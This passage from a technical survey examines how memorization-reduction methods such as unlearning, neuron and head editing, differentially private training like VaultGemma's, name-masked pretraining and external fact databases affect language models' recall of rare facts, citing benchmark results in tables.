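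The model trained without the passages also correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the recited passages. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transferred internal signals from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that had not. In most layers, more than half of the transfers that produced the next memorized token still worked when the receiving model processed the signal with its own weights. Much of the recitation thus depended on ordinary language ability. Models from later in training, which predict text better, also memorized longer stretches after the same number of exposures.

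Huang, Yang and Potts then tested three existing removal methods on a small GPT-Neo model by changing a few words of the prompt or shifting its starting point. For two of the methods, the share of supposedly removed passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. The third, which switches off neurons, prevented recitation more reliably but often made the model repeat itself.

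These findings don't rule out the separation that Merullo and colleagues report. Their edit preserved logic and reading, but it raised perplexity and made the model lose many facts. Recitation seems easier to separate from reasoning than from stored knowledge.

Huang, Yang and Potts also write that the texts language models memorize are "neither long-tail nor noisy". They mean that models mostly recite text that appears many times in the training data, unlike the rare images in Feldman's theory. If so, a model can do well on rare cases without reciting text, and removing memorized text does damage because ordinary training stores it together with what the model uses for rare cases.

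### Unlearning that destroys what it should keep

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured such damage for eight unlearning methods. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BBC articles, then tried to make it forget some of the articles and keep the rest. The table gives word-overlap scores from 0 to 100.

| | Recitation, removed articles | Facts, removed articles | Facts, kept articles |
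|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Preference optimization plus a penalty for drift | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, and has no natural stopping point. Here it removed the articles by destroying the model's ability to answer questions about any article. Preference optimization, which trains the model to disfavor the unwanted text, also scored zero when Lee and colleagues used it without a safeguard. The version in the table penalizes the model when its predictions on kept articles drift from those of the original model. The task vector method trains the model further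 on the unwanted articles and then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. The model kept the facts but still recited the articles.

The model retrained without the removed articles performed as well on the kept ones as the original model did, so the loss was avoidable. The damage came from the unlearning methods, not from the absence of the articles, and it grew when Lee and colleagues removed more text or made several removals in a row. The losses from unlearning in CoTaEval may have the same cause.

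MUSE comes closer to testing rare knowledge than most benchmarks. The BBC articles appeared after the release of Llama 2, so the model could have learned the facts in them only from the fine-tuning articles. But Lee and colleagues did not compare facts by how many articles mentioned them.

### Preparing for removal during training

If ordinary training mixes recitation with other abilities, a developer could instead train the model so that recited text is easier to remove later. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) do this in *Memorization Sinks* by setting aside neurons for memorization. In their small-scale test, 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP were active for every document. The rest formed a pool, and each document activated its own fixed subset of that pool. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

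The method relies on forgetting. Between two copies of a story, training on other documents overwrites the exact wording stored in the shared neurons. The story's own neurons are mostly inactive then, so they keep the wording. When the story appears again, they already predict it well, so training pushes the shared neurons less to store it again. The shared neurons still learn general patterns because those occur in many documents.

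Ghosal and colleagues first tried a simpler scheme in which repeated documents could change only the memorization neurons. It failed because the rest of the model learned nothing from those documents but still came to depend on the memorization neurons, which would later be removed.

They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text plus a small number of simple children's stories, some repeated. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models, and better than models that had seen each story only once.

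This is encouraging for rare kinds of text, because the stories were a small part of the data and the models kept the benefit of repeating them. It is little evidence about rare facts, because the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text. A fact whose only source is one much-repeated document might be stored in that document's neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. The method also has to recognize copies of the same document. It tolerated recognition errors in 10 percent of cases but worked much less well at 50 percent.

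### Smaller cuts

Other methods change less of the trained model to try to limit the damage. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit neurons instead of switching them off, because one neuron can serve several purposes and switching it off may do unnecessary harm. Each neuron adds a list of numbers, its output vector, to the model's internal state, which makes some next tokens more probable and others less. The method changes the vector so that it stops making a chosen word of the recited passage more probable, while changing its effect on all other words as little as possible.

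With at most five such changes per passage, the researchers could still recover 24 percent of 634 passages from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model when they tried 21 outputs for each. Editing one passage at a time changed accuracy on common benchmarks by less than 0.4 points. However, the edits disrupted the model's predictions in 19 percent of the other contexts where it had correctly predicted the same word. If the chosen word were the name of a rarely prescribed drug, the model might also fail to produce that name when answering a medical question.

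The damage also grows with the number of edits. After 50 edits, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 52.9 on average, and accuracy on questions about facts from Wikidata had fallen by 15.3 points. The result varied greatly with the order of the edits. Since large models can recite far more than 100 passages, the small damage from one edit is a poor guide to the damage from removing them all. Hakimi and colleagues did not sort the factual questions by rarity.

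Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They searched for heads the model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 XL, this left 471 of 1,200 heads active. The number of sequences the model recited after a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.2. The choice of heads mattered, since switching off the same number at random raised perplexity to 147.

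Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured performance only on the benchmark they had used to choose heads, though on a separate portion of it. They repeated the experiment with a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, again using it both to choose heads and to measure performance. A head that helps only with rare inputs would look redundant in these tests. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may not reflect factual recall.

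### Much-copied passages and rare ones

Most of these methods treat all memorized text alike. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) apply Prashanth and colleagues' distinction between recitation (more than five copies in the training data) and recollection (five or fewer). Using Pythia models at many stages of training, they calculated how an update on other text would change the loss on each passage.

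For much-copied passages, training on other text tended to raise the loss again, so the model needed further copies to keep them memorized. For rare passages, other text had close to no effect on average for most of training, which explains how a few copies could be enough. The researchers stopped the models from reciting either kind of passage by setting at most a few in ten thousand weights to zero. With the smaller of these cuts, the loss on passages the models had not memorized rose by less than 0.1. The researchers did not check for other side effects, so the experiment does not show whether the models retained facts.

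The model may not have truly memorized some of the rare passages. Huang, Yang and Potts examined sequences that a Pythia model reproduced even though they seemed rare in its training data. More than half were standard templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and others were slight variants of common text. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repeating patterns, but templates in ordinary prose could have remained.

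If the finding holds for genuine rare text, it may explain why the K-FAC edit damages rare knowledge. Training on other text hardly affects the model's memory of these passages, so that memory probably depends on weight directions that little other text uses. Such directions look flat on average, and the edit deletes them first. Frequently copied text may share more directions with other text, which would help explain why the edited OLMo model could still reproduce the Constitution after losing its knowledge of who runs many companies.

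## Training under differential privacy

Training under differential privacy provably limits what a model can learn from any one record, whereas no method for editing a finished model comes with a proof that the memorized text is gone. The limit that protects a patient's diagnosis also restricts how much the model can learn about a fact that only one paper reports.

### The guarantee and the algorithm

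A training method is differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one record and any outcome,

P(outcome when training includes the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome when it does not) + δ

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one record can raise or lower the probability of an outcome. An outcome is anything one can observe about the trained model, such as its answer to a question. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so a small ε means strong privacy. The other term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit doesn't hold.

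McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual algorithm, DP-SGD. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the weights that the record calls for.
3. Clip the gradient by shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer.
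4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the result.
5. Use this noisy average to update the weights.

Clipping limits how far any record can move the weights in one update, and the noise hides movements of that size. Software calculates the ε and δ of the whole training run from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of records and the number of updates.

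### How much one record can teach

Suppose a model that has never seen a certain fact would guess it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a developer adds one record that states the fact and trains at ε = 2, the probability can rise by at most a factor of 7.4, to 0.07 percent. However clearly the record states the fact, the model will almost always get it wrong. (The probability is an average over the random choices in training, and δ is too small to matter here.)

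If k records state the fact, the largest possible factor is e^(kε), a rule known as group privacy.

| Records that state the fact | Highest possible chance of a correct answer at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | practically no limit |

The guarantee therefore restricts this fact until it appears in at least five separate records. If the chance of guessing the fact were 1 in a million, it would take seven. With ε = 8 instead of 2, the original fact would take two. These are minimums under the guarantee, and a model may need many more records to learn the fact in practice.

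The guarantee limits how well a model can learn a fact from one example, but the limit is much looser when the fact has few possible answers. With ten equally likely classes, one example can raise the chance of a correct label from 10 to 74 percent at ε = 2. For a yes-or-no question, it can in principle raise the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 93 percent.

Feldman uses the same reasoning to calculate how many singletons a private classifier must get wrong, then uses τ₁ to find the resulting loss of accuracy. A weak form of privacy is enough for the proof. It protects only the labels and assumes the method releases a single prediction. In Feldman's ten-class examples, an ε of about 1.8 reduces accuracy as much as capping every memorization score at 0.5.

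### Early losses, and who bore them

Early private classifiers were less accurate than ordinary ones. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training more than doubled the error rate on two image datasets. Accuracy fell from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that the accuracy lost to differentially private training falls mainly on groups with few examples. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary network still recognized 97 percent of the 8s, but one trained with differential privacy (ε = 6.2) recognized only 77 percent. Accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99 to 98 percent. With only 50 examples of the 8, the private network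 did not learn the digit at all.

A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The network was still getting many of them wrong, so their gradients were large, and clipping removed most of their effect. The noise then obscured much of what remained. Either clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93 percent.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and less common groups of animals. The private model did well on reptiles despite having few pictures of them, so group size was not the only factor. Training on rare examples more often is a common remedy for imbalance, but it does not combine directly with DP-SGD because it gives those examples more influence than the privacy calculation accounts for. Li and colleagues object more generally that privacy methods designed to suppress noise also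 discard valid but atypical examples.

The loss on the 8s came from the training algorithm, not the privacy guarantee, so a better algorithm might reduce it. At an ε of 6.2, the guarantee would allow a network to learn from even a single example which of ten digits it shows. But the guarantee does limit what any algorithm can learn about a hard-to-guess fact that appears in one record.

### What counts as a record in VaultGemma

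In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and at the time the largest open model trained from scratch under differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its privacy parameters as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together.

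Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the announcement *VaultGemma* that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, a model trained with differential privacy "essentially does not know that fact". The model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

However, one source can supply several sequences. A long paper that states a fact in its summary and again in its conclusion may supply two records. Google also included some documents up to seven times, though most fewer than three, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The guarantee therefore does not rule out the model learning a fact that appears in only one document, if that document was included five times. The drug interaction described in two papers would have at least two records and perhaps several more.

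A stricter definition would treat everything one person wrote as a single record, so a patient's fifty posts about a rare illness would count as one. McKenna and colleagues say some applications may need this kind of guarantee. It would protect the patient much better, but it would also keep the model from learning an uncommon fact that only one person has written about, however often.

The noise makes learning harder than the guarantee alone requires. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences in each, and a given sequence contributed to about four updates. Its total push on the weights was therefore at most about four times the clipping length. The noise added in the same direction over all the updates would build up to about 190 times the clipping length, so roughly fifty sequences would have to push the same way to match it. This rough calculation ignores changes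 in the size of the updates and any correction of the noise by later training, but it suggests why five records may be far too few.

### What VaultGemma lost

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, its closest non-private relative, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. The last two rows of the table give their results.

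| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported claims, AI articles | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

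VaultGemma kept 94 percent of Gemma 3's score on social situations but only 28 percent on trivia, the benchmark here that depends most on stored facts. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between the two models, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. On science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which came out before those articles existed. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3 percent on the science articles and 49.4 percent on the AI articles.

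These results fit the prediction that private training mainly removes factual recall. They don't show how much of the loss fell on rare facts, because neither study sorted its questions by how often the answers occur in the training data.

In exchange, VaultGemma produced no exact or near-exact copies of its training data when Google ran the prefix test for recitation on about a million training passages. Every earlier Gemma model that Google tested had produced some.

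But most passages in a random sample have few copies, so the test mainly covered text that models seldom recite anyway. Diwan, Wang and Alabi used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for a Llama model of about the same size and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8 percent.

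This does not contradict the guarantee, which weakens with each additional copy of a passage. At VaultGemma's settings, the guarantee no longer limits memorization of even an unguessable passage after about a dozen copies, because the allowance δ also grows with the number of copies. Passages that occur five times in the Pile may well occur more often in Google's much larger collection.

Differentially private training does nearly the opposite of what a developer worried about copyright needs. It suppresses memorization least for the famous, much-copied books that models reproduce at length, and most for text that appears only once, which models may need for rare cases.

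### How often a fact has to recur

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained it for 15 passes through the data and varied how often facts appeared, from 1 to 60 times per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

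The guarantee can't explain this failure either, because at ε = 13 it would allow a model to learn from a single record a fact it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of guessing. The noise in DP-SGD prevented the learning. But the numbers don't carry over to large models, since VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and a small training run can't use the very large batches that make the noise tolerable.

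Private training can also lead a model to state falsehoods where it lacks a fact. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The private versions spread their probability over more next tokens, and on new subjects this could make a wrong token more likely than the right one. On many science topics, the private model predicted the real article better than the ordinary model but made fewer correct claims when writing its own. A developer who judged the models by perplexity could have missed this loss of factual accuracy.

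### More data and larger batches

Google's researchers argue that better methods can steadily narrow the gap between private and ordinary models. Larger batches help because the algorithm adds noise once per update, so a pattern that many records share stands out more clearly. In the MNIST experiment, larger batches reduced the difference between common and rare digits, but they also raised ε, since each image was more likely to be in any given batch. A developer with more records can enlarge the batches without raising ε.

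McKenna and colleagues measured these effects in language models with up to 778 million parameters. With 100 million records and ε = 1, more computing power helped little once the model had about 114 million parameters. Further progress required more data or a larger ε. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well might require text from a billion people and an ε of about 10.

They also found that the best private model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. This further hurts performance on rare cases, because smaller models retain less of what they learn from infrequent examples. Loosening the privacy guarantee does not quickly remove the problem. At ε = 1,000, the guarantee offers no meaningful protection against someone trying to find out whether a record was in the training data, yet the best balance between data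 and model size was still closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

More data helps with facts that recur. If one record in a million states a fact, a collection of 10 million records contains about ten such statements and a collection of a billion contains about a thousand. The combined signal grows even though the limit on each record's influence, e^ε, stays the same. For the same reason, more data does not help with a fact that still occurs in only one record. Additional data might repeat that fact, but as long as the data has a long tail, it will also add new facts that occur only once.

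### Private fine-tuning on top of public data

Another way to narrow the gap is to train on public text without differential privacy and apply it only to later training on sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) used this approach for a code-completion model, and Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a version for companies that want to fine-tune on their own data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) improved the mixture of public text, which lowered an email-completion model's perplexity by about 13 percent at ε = 1.

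The drawback is that the public text is unprotected. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that a model may already have memorized personal details from that text, and that private fine-tuning will not erase them.

This approach, however, does much less harm to rare knowledge than private training from scratch. In the GPT-J experiment, private fine-tuning caused no significant loss of facts the model had learned earlier, but it did not improve the model's accuracy on new facts. For recent AI products and related topics, 32.9 percent of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 31.6 percent after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. A hospital that fine-tuned a model this way could preserve the model's knowledge of published drug interactions, but the model would probably learn little about an interaction that appears only in the records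 of one or two patients.

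## Pretraining without names and supplying the facts by search

After the curvature edit, OLMo 2 could no longer recall many facts, but it could still use facts supplied in its prompt. Some researchers want to remove facts on purpose and have models look them up.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy thinks training on internet text fills a model with knowledge and, separately, teaches it to solve problems. He would remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters. The core would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks everything up can't reason internally, but it would hold nothing "esoteric", so rare facts would be the first to be removed from the weights.

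Karpathy also thinks remembering common cases can hurt a model on uncommon ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's example from the interview. Coding models kept misunderstanding nanochat, a program Karpathy wrote in an unusual way, because they remembered how people typically write such programs.

### Replacing names with placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea by training models on text without names. A name detector finds the names of people, places, organizations, products, events and the like, and software replaces each one with a placeholder. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model can follow what one person does within an article but can't collect facts about that person from many articles.

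Questions and retrieved passages go through the same process, and software restores the names in the answer. This table adapts one of the paper's examples (GPE is the detector's code for countries, states and cities).

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Where was Leonardo DiCaprio born? |
| Retrieved passage | Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles. |
| Input to the model | Where was PERSON442 born? PERSON442 was born in GPE861. |
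| Model's output | GPE861 |
| Answer shown to the user | Los Angeles |

The method suppresses facts about named things, but not wording. A novel with its names replaced is still mostly the same text, and Cohen and colleagues did not test whether their models recite it. Some rare facts may also survive because the detector has no category for drugs or diseases. A sentence about a drug interaction might stay intact unless the detector labels a drug's brand name as a product.

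The team trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. For each size, it trained one model on the original text and another on text with placeholders, and kept the other settings the same. It also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter pair on 10 and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. Because this is very little training, the team then fine-tuned every model separately for each test.

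### Scores with and without retrieved text

The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 10 billion tokens. For the last four rows, a search program gave both models the same five Wikipedia passages per question.

| | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements, closed-book (LAMA) | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia questions, closed-book (SQuAD) | 24.7 | 1.1 |
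| Natural Questions, with retrieved text | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved text | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions, share not answered | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA, share not answered | 10% | 17% |

Recall from memory almost disappeared, while scores with retrieved text rose by about a fifth to a quarter. The gain was 8.4 points when the search missed the right passage and 3.3 points when it found it.

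The loss of recall seems real, because closed-book accuracy was only 2.9 percent even when the researchers left the names in the questions. A closed-book test with placeholders would prove little, since nobody could answer "Where was PERSON442 born?" from memory.

It is less clear that the gain with retrieved text comes from the missing knowledge. The placeholders do some of the reading for the model, since the answer to a "where" question will usually be one of the few GPE labels in the passages. The ordinary model had no such labels. Two of the team's other experiments suggest that this matters:

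- Replacing each name in the training text with a random name of the same type also separates names from facts, but it raised the score on Natural Questions only from 35.7 to 38.1.
- On FEVER, a fact-checking test, a knowledgeless model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when it received the real names. Ordinary models scored between 83 and 88, so the placeholders probably accounted for a good part of the lead.

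The researchers did not repeat the second experiment on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Some of their figures also conflict. On one commonsense test, the knowledgeless models scored at most 48.3 percent in the main comparison but 69.2 percent in a later one.

### The names the detector misses

Cohen and colleagues did not break down any results by how rare the names were. They estimate that the detector misses 10 to 13 percent of name mentions, and they think these are more often rare names. If so, the method would hide famous people from the model and leave some obscure ones in the training text, the reverse of what Karpathy proposes. That would also be bad for privacy, because most private individuals have rare names. The low closed-book scores are only weak evidence against this, since standard tests ask mostly about things with Wikipedia articles.

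Missed names can also cause errors when the model answers questions. If the detector catches a name in the question but not in the passage, the model has to connect PERSON442 with a name it has never seen. At a miss rate of 13 percent, the detector would catch a name in only one of the two texts about 23 percent of the time if misses were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because the detector will tend to miss the same names in both texts. Different forms of a name cause a similar problem, because "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" get different placeholders.

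### Finding a rare fact

A model with almost no stored facts depends on search, which also works less well for rare things. Older search programs such as BM25, which Cohen and colleagues used, look for passages that share words with the question. Newer ones, called dense retrievers, turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and look for similar lists. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that an early dense retriever had trouble telling rare entities apart and did worse than BM25 on simple factual questions.

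Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *RPDR* that the problem persists. They built RPDR, a dense retriever with extra training on questions about rare entities. Using PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, they checked whether the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer and measured how often GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered correctly with the retrieved text.

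| Search method | Answer found, rare entities | Answer found, frequent entities | Correct answers, rare | Correct answers, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (memory only) | – | – | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 30.5% | 42.6% |
| NV-Embed (dense) | 55.0% | 89.9% | – | – |
| RPDR (dense) | 74.5% | 81.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

The best search method nearly doubled accuracy on rare entities, but this was still lower than GPT-3.5's accuracy on frequent entities from memory alone. A typical mistake was to confuse similar names. When asked where Pope John XIX was born, a dense retriever returned a page about John X of Antioch. Extra training fixed that case, but RPDR still had difficulty with names with unusual spellings.

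Search is harder still when the question doesn't name the thing it is about. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the Wikipedia page of a related entity as the query, such as the page on an architectural style when the target was a particular church. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, ranked the right page among the top 50 of 800 about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random order. Some pages were consistently hard to find, and the researchers could predict which ones from the lists of numbers that represent the pages.

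The fact must also be in the collection that the program searches. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), which studies questions about images, reports 70.1 percent accuracy on popular entities and 44.9 percent on rare ones. Adding about 140 million passages generated from a public database raised accuracy on rare entities to 52.7 percent, so poor coverage explained only part of the gap. To find the drug interaction described in two papers, the program would need at least one of those papers in its collection, and a search limited to Wikipedia would probably miss it.

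### Deciding what to look up

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a model with little factual knowledge would still search when it needed to, by letting the models decide when to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched for 56 percent of questions, compared with 41 percent for the ordinary one, and gave fewer answers without support in the evidence (13.2 percent versus 21.5 percent).

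This is an improvement, but a model that can recall almost nothing should search nearly every time. The score is also hard to explain, because it is the same 44.9 the model reached when it received passages for every question. If the model could answer hardly any questions without searching, it must have been right on nearly 80 percent of those it searched for. Either it was remarkably good at choosing when and how to search, or the two scores measure different things.

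A model that knows less does not necessarily search more. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on questions that require combining several facts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model knew less than the 32-billion one, yet it searched less often and often guessed. Training it on examples in which the larger model always searched raised its score on one benchmark from 42.3 to 57.6, close to the larger model's 60.3. The small model was also poor at judging what it knew. When each model had to answer from memory the 5 percent of queries it was most confident about, the small model's score dropped by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the larger model.

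Developers can train a model to search even when it doesn't need to. *AdaSearch* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to search for every question, including those it could answer from memory. The extra searches are wasteful in an ordinary model, but this habit would suit a model trained without factual knowledge.

Choosing the right search terms is harder to teach. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of AI agents as they searched a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. More than half of the queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved. The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure events from the previous 90 days. Agents with web search scored 25 to 40 points lower on these than on an older test, although people needed about as much effort for both.

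The drop may mean that agents need background knowledge to guess what to search for, in which case a cognitive core would search badly. Or the agents may have learned to rely on memory because they had so much of it, as Karpathy suspects, and would search better without it. These agents all had extensive knowledge, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For rare cases, the difficulty of searching depends largely on whether the question names what to search for, such as both drugs, or only describes a patient's symptoms.

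### Keeping facts in a database

Another design removes individual facts from what the model learns but leaves the names in place. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact has an entity (e.g. Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and a value (August 15, 1769). The resulting database holds 54.6 million facts.

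In the training text, a lookup comes just before each fact. The model learns to write the query ("Napoleon, birth date"), but the training loss excludes the value that the database returns. The date then appears again in the sentence, where the model can copy it from the lookup. Unlike the goldfish loss, this method deliberately excludes tokens that carry facts. When the trained model writes a query, software finds the closest database entry and inserts its value, or "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

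The table compares models on the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and on completing factual statements.

| | Supported claims in biographies | Completed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Same size, with the database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same size, with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

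With the database, the small model performed nearly as well as a model 18 times its size. Without it, the small model still completed 38.5 percent of the statements, so its weights held some of the facts. Ordinary retrieval of whole passages completed 75.8 percent of the statements, compared with 58.7 percent for the database method in a slightly smaller model, but it did worse on biographies.

Deleting entries also removes facts much more cleanly than unlearning does. In a test with invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries about some of the authors. The model then behaved much like one that had never trained on those authors, and it kept its other abilities.

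This design should handle rare facts better than storing them in weights, because a fact needs to be entered in a database only once. A database can also hold far more. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a similar system, cites an estimate that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 382 million parameters could hold about 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million facts, less than the roughly 15 bits needed to specify a date within a single century.

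However, Zhao and colleagues did not compare rare facts with common ones, and their method of matching queries to database entries could confuse similar names, as dense retrievers do. The database also stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. A birth date fits this format, but a drug interaction that is dangerous only above a certain dose, and only for patients with weak kidneys, does not fit easily.

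## When the missing knowledge concerns safety

A doctor who never hears of a rare drug interaction may injure a patient, while a wrong birth date in a biography does little harm. Many facts that protect people appear in only a few documents. Other rare facts are dangerous, such as laboratory methods that make a virus spread more easily, and some developers try to keep them out of their models. Because both kinds of fact can be rare, a method that removes one may also remove the other. The harm from a missing fact also depends on whether the model's answer is a guess or a statement that it lacks the information.

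### Leaving out publishers who object

The surest way to keep a model from reciting a publisher's text is to leave that text out of the training data. Many websites now request this in robots.txt, a file that lists which automated programs may collect their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses when its developer honors these requests, which they call the data compliance gap.

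The researchers took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, which cut the data by 8 percent. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the reduced version. The two models scored almost the same on ten general tests, averaging 42.5 and 42.8 respectively. The second was ahead only because of a 5.3-point lead on one test, and it averaged 0.3 points lower on the other nine. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. They think smaller sites and republished articles supplied most of the same knowledge.

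Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues continued training the models built on the reduced data, with or without data from the major medical sites that had opted out. The table gives scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical papers, and on a test of judging health and science claims.

| | PubMedQA | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, without the medical sites | 57.4 | 41.5 |
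| 100 billion tokens, with them | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens, without the medical sites | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens, with them | 63.0 | 46.9 |

In the longer runs, restoring the medical sites raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Restoring news sites or math and science sites instead changed these scores by at most 0.2 and 1.1 points, so the medical gains are probably more than noise. The shorter runs showed almost no gain.

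Neither test provides much evidence about rare facts. PubMedQA usually supplies a paper's abstract with the question, so it partly tests reading. The researchers also wrote 1,000 factual questions about New York Times articles. Honoring the opt-outs shortened the longest copied stretches by about 8 percent and lowered the score on these questions from 28.9 to 27.5. They interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the drop is 14 questions and could be due to chance.

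### Facts that few documents contain

When sites opt out, widely reported facts are much more likely than rare ones to remain available elsewhere. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of documents matching text on Medical Xpress, a medical news site, only from 0.70 to 0.64 percent, because other sites carried the same text. But few sites are likely to republish a case report about two rarely prescribed drugs.

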